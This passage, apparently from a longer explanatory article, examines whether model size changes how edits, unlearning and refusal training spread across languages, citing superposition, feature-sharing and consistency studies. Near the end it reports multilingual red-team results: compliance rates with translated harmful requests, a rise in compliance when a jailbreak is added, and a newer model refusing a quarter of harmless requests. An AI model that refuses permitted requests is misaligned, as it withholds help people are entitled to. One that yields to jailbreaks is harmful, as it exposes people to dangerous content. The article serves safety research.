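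They would then edit a fact, unlearn it or train a refusal in one language, stop once the change in that language reached a fixed amount, and test the other language. Repeating this with the languages swapped would separate the effect of the source language's share from that of the evaluation language's share. Scoring answers by meaning would keep tokenization from distorting the comparison between real languages.

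The experiment would also have to distinguish a language's share from its total amount of text. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, raising the clone's share from 1% to 10% also gives the model ten times as much clone text. A second series could keep the clone at 1 billion tokens and cut the English text to 9 billion, which also raises the clone's share to 10%. If spread changed in the first series but not in the second, the amount of clone text would be the more likely cause. Cutting the English text would also make the model worse at English, so the researchers would need a third series that varied the amount of English text while keeping the clone's share fixed.

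## How does model size change the answer?

Making a model larger could change both kinds of locality. A larger model has more room, so unrelated knowledge should overlap less and an intervention should damage less of it. Larger models also seem to represent more concepts in a form shared across languages, so the intended change should spread further between languages. Both effects would help the woman in Lyon who wants her address deleted, but the second would make it harder to keep a new Norwegian ambulance number out of the model's Japanese answers.

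There is little direct evidence for either effect, because very few researchers have applied the same intervention to several sizes of one model and tested it in several languages.

### Why might a larger model suffer less accidental damage?

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a text is about chemistry. Models can represent a feature as a direction in the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. A list of m numbers allows at most m directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes some interference between features, and networks use more overlap when few features are active at once.

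Suppose a model has to represent three dangerous topics with only two numbers. The topics' directions overlap least when they are 120 degrees apart. A later layer computes how strongly to refuse as the inner product of the topic's direction and a list of weights, r. To make the model refuse more often on nerve agents, a developer adds (1, 0) to r. In a larger model with three numbers, the developer adds (1, 0, 0).

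| Topic | Direction, two numbers | Change in refusal score | Direction, three numbers | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | (1, 0) | +1 | (1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| Forged passports | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Letter bombs | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

In the smaller model, no choice of r avoids the damage, because the three directions add up to zero and so the three changes must too. Adding (1, 0.58) instead would protect refusals on forged passports, but the score for letter bombs would fall by 1.

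For larger numbers of features, take one feature, square its inner product with each of the others and add up the squares. If n features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and n is at least m, this sum averages at least

n/m − 1

With 10,000 features, the minimum is 9 in 1,000 dimensions, 4 in 2,000 dimensions and 0 in 10,000.

But a model with twice the dimensions might also learn twice as many features, leaving the minimum unchanged. Research on toy models suggests this could happen. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes small networks that leave out some features when they have too few dimensions, so extra dimensions could go to those features. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models operate close to their full capacity. A larger language model may likewise use its extra dimensions for knowledge that the smaller one lacked.

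Competition between languages decreases as models grow, both in translation experiments and in the ATLAS scaling law, but pretraining results poorly predict collateral damage from safety interventions.

### Do larger models share more between languages?

The evidence that languages share more in larger models comes from examining the internals of trained models. Extra capacity does not explain why sharing would increase. If anything, storing a concept once for all languages would be more useful in a model with less capacity.

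Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Its researchers found the features using the method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which trains a more interpretable component to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. They gave the models paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the features active in each pair of translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Haiku's greater overlap was especially clear between Chinese and the two European languages.

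The researchers also tested whether Haiku used the shared features. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in each language and replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, found using an English prompt. Haiku then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. This is good evidence that the languages share the concept, although the test changed the model's activity for one question and did not change its weights. The comparison by size is weaker evidence because it covers only two models, which may also differ in their training data.

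Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 20 open models with up to 9 billion weights in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For each of six languages, they listed the neurons whose removal consistently changed the model's output. They called a neuron shared if it was on all six lists and called the rest of each list exclusive, although by their formula a neuron on five lists would still count as exclusive. Their first measure is

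shared neuron ratio = number of shared neurons / average number of exclusive neurons per language

The second measure is how much the shared neurons matter compared with the exclusive ones. For each language, the rise in perplexity per shared neuron switched off is divided by the rise per exclusive neuron switched off. The model's language-agnostic score is log(1 + average), where the average is of this ratio over the languages.

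In the Qwen1.5 models, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 models, switching off the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off the exclusive ones. Together they made up well under 1% of all neurons in most models.

This large change came with newer models, not larger ones. Chen and colleagues grouped models from the same family by size, and within these groups the shared neuron ratio rose with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. The Qwen groups contained at most three models each, so a high correlation is not very surprising. Newer models usually differ in the amount and mixture of their training text, either of which could have increased sharing. The best hint that size matters is the language-agnostic score, which the researchers rated as low for Llama 3.2 1B, medium for Llama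 3.2 3B and high for Llama 3.1 8B, though the 8B model belongs to a different release.

More training text can bring languages closer without any change in model size. In the monolingual models that Zhou and colleagues compared, translations became more similar as the training text grew from 5 to 10 megabytes, and again from 100 to 1,000 megabytes. Each of these two comparisons was between models of the same size. Shared representations also do not seem to require a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that they formed even in models trained without English or without any dominant language.

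### Larger models can still disagree with themselves

If larger models stored more of their facts in a shared form, they should give the same answer in different languages more often. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They asked about 6,800 questions in 17 languages, each with about ten possible answers, and had each model rank the answers by probability. They scored the agreement between two languages on each question as

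consistency = Σ wⱼ × (answers in both top-j lists) / j

The weights wⱼ are proportional to e^(−j) and add up to 1, so the top answers count most. Suppose a model ranks the original language of *The Godfather* as Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and as Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The two lists share the first answer, one of the first two and all three, so the consistency is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The consistency doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

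These are the averages for five sizes of BLOOM, in percent:

| Weights | 0.56 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.7 billion | 3 billion | 7.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21.1 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
| Consistency between languages | 23.1 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 26.3 |

The larger model was slightly more consistent, so Qi and colleagues' conclusion that larger models know more but are not more consistent is slightly too strong. Two random rankings of ten answers would have an average consistency of about 16%. The models went from roughly 7 points above chance to 10, a small gain for a model with almost 13 times as many weights.

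The average may also hide larger gains in some languages. BLOOM does not officially support all 17 languages. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose from 42% to 56% in English but only from 16.6% to 16.8% in Hungarian, so the largest model has little new knowledge in Hungarian to share.

Edits seem to spread more between languages with higher consistency. Using ROME on the 3-billion-weight BLOOM, the researchers changed Elon Musk's employer from Tesla to Chanel in English, then compared the probabilities of the two answers. Chanel's share rose from at most 4% in any language to 57% in English, 82% in Spanish and 60% in Vietnamese, but only 42% in Hungarian and 5% in Greek. Spanish and Vietnamese had consistency scores of about 50% with English, compared with about 25% for Hungarian and Greek. If consistency does predict spread, its slow growth with model size suggests that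 edits would not spread much further in the larger BLOOM models. But this test covered only a handful of facts and one model size.

### The same intervention at two sizes

The detoxification study by Li and colleagues is one of the few that applied the same intervention to two sizes of one model. Toxicity fell more in the smaller BLOOM model than in the larger one, but the researchers trained all the weights only in the smaller model.

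To check how much this mattered, they trained the smaller model both ways for the same number of steps. It stayed more toxic when they trained only the small set of added weights, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the training method. An average over languages also can't distinguish a stronger effect from a wider one, so researchers would need to compare the improvement in each language with the improvement in English. At both sizes, languages that the model matched well with English improved more, with similar correlations of 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.66 in the larger.

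Chen and colleagues continued pretraining Llama models of three sizes on general text, changing only the shared neurons, only the exclusive ones, or a random set of equal size. On math problems in five languages, the 1-billion-weight model gained 3.1 points from training its shared neurons and 4.2 from training its exclusive ones. The 3-billion-weight model gained 5.7 points from its shared neurons and 3.6 from its exclusive ones. On a general knowledge test, the 8-billion-weight model gained only 0.1 points from its shared neurons and 1.7 from its exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues think the shared neurons of the largest model had little left to learn. The training text covered all the languages in the tests, though, so these gains don't show whether training in one language spreads further in a larger model.

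The closest evidence on collateral damage comes from Hawkins and colleagues. They found that harmless fine-tuning generally changed safety less in models with 3 to 4 billion weights than in models with 1 billion or fewer, although the fourfold rise in Portuguese compliance occurred in one of the larger models.

Researchers more often repeat an experiment on a different family of models than on a different size. Verma and colleagues tested different families for editing, and Xiang and colleagues did so for unlearning. Lizzo and Heck compared unlearning in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, and found that both the pattern and the amount of spread varied. These comparisons show whether a result is specific to one model, but not how size affects it. Wu and colleagues tested their editing system on models with at most 7 billion weights and suggest trying it on models with more than 70 billion.

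### Is a newer model safer because it is larger?

Comparisons of finished models can at least show whether size is a good guide to safety across languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested several open models. They took harmful English requests from HarmBench and WildGuard, replaced the dangerous words with placeholders, and translated these templates into as many as 60 languages. They then filled the placeholders with new dangerous terms and, separately, with harmless terms to test whether models refuse too much.

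Three of the models belong to the Swiss Apertus family. The first two came out together, and the third is a newer version of the smaller one. The figures are percentages:

| | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Apertus v1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, HarmBench, original English | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Compliance, HarmBench, translated | 10.1 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Compliance, WildGuard, original English | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
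| Compliance, WildGuard, translated | 10.5 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Harmless requests refused, HarmBench templates | 10.2 | 5.3 | 25.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model was no safer than the smaller one on translated requests, and its gap between English and the other languages was wider. When the researchers filled the templates with local references, such as organizations or events from the relevant culture, the larger model complied about half as often as the smaller one on HarmBench (6.0% against 12.2%) but slightly more often on WildGuard (9.3% against 8.7%).

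The newer 8-billion-weight model complied far less often than either older one, so the improvement can't be due to size. Part of the improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind, including a quarter of the harmless ones. That figure may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Adding a jailbreak, wording designed to get around refusals, made the newer model much less safe. It then complied with 24.6% of requests, compared with 31.8% for its predecessor.

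Other families show the same weak connection with size. Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) complied with 5.3% of translated HarmBench requests, while GPT-OSS (20 billion) and Qwen3.5 (27 billion) each complied with 0.4%. Differences in safety training could easily outweigh any effect of size.

The wider gap in the larger Apertus model does not prove that its English safety training spread less, because the smaller model may have failed more often to write a usable answer in other languages.

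### What about frontier models?

Much less is known about interventions in the most capable models. Knowledge editing and most unlearning methods require access to the weights, so outside researchers have worked on open models, usually with fewer than 10 billion weights. Anthropic's comparison covers a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model is now several generations old, and shared features are only indirect evidence of what an edit or safety training would do.

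Rates of compliance with harmful requests in each language would show how well a frontier model's safeguards work for speakers of that language, but not how far English training had spread. To measure that, a developer could take several sizes of one model from before safety training and train each to refuse harmful requests in English until they all complied equally rarely. Testing them in other languages would then show whether refusals spread further in the larger models, and testing them on harmless requests and general knowledge would show whether the larger models were damaged less.
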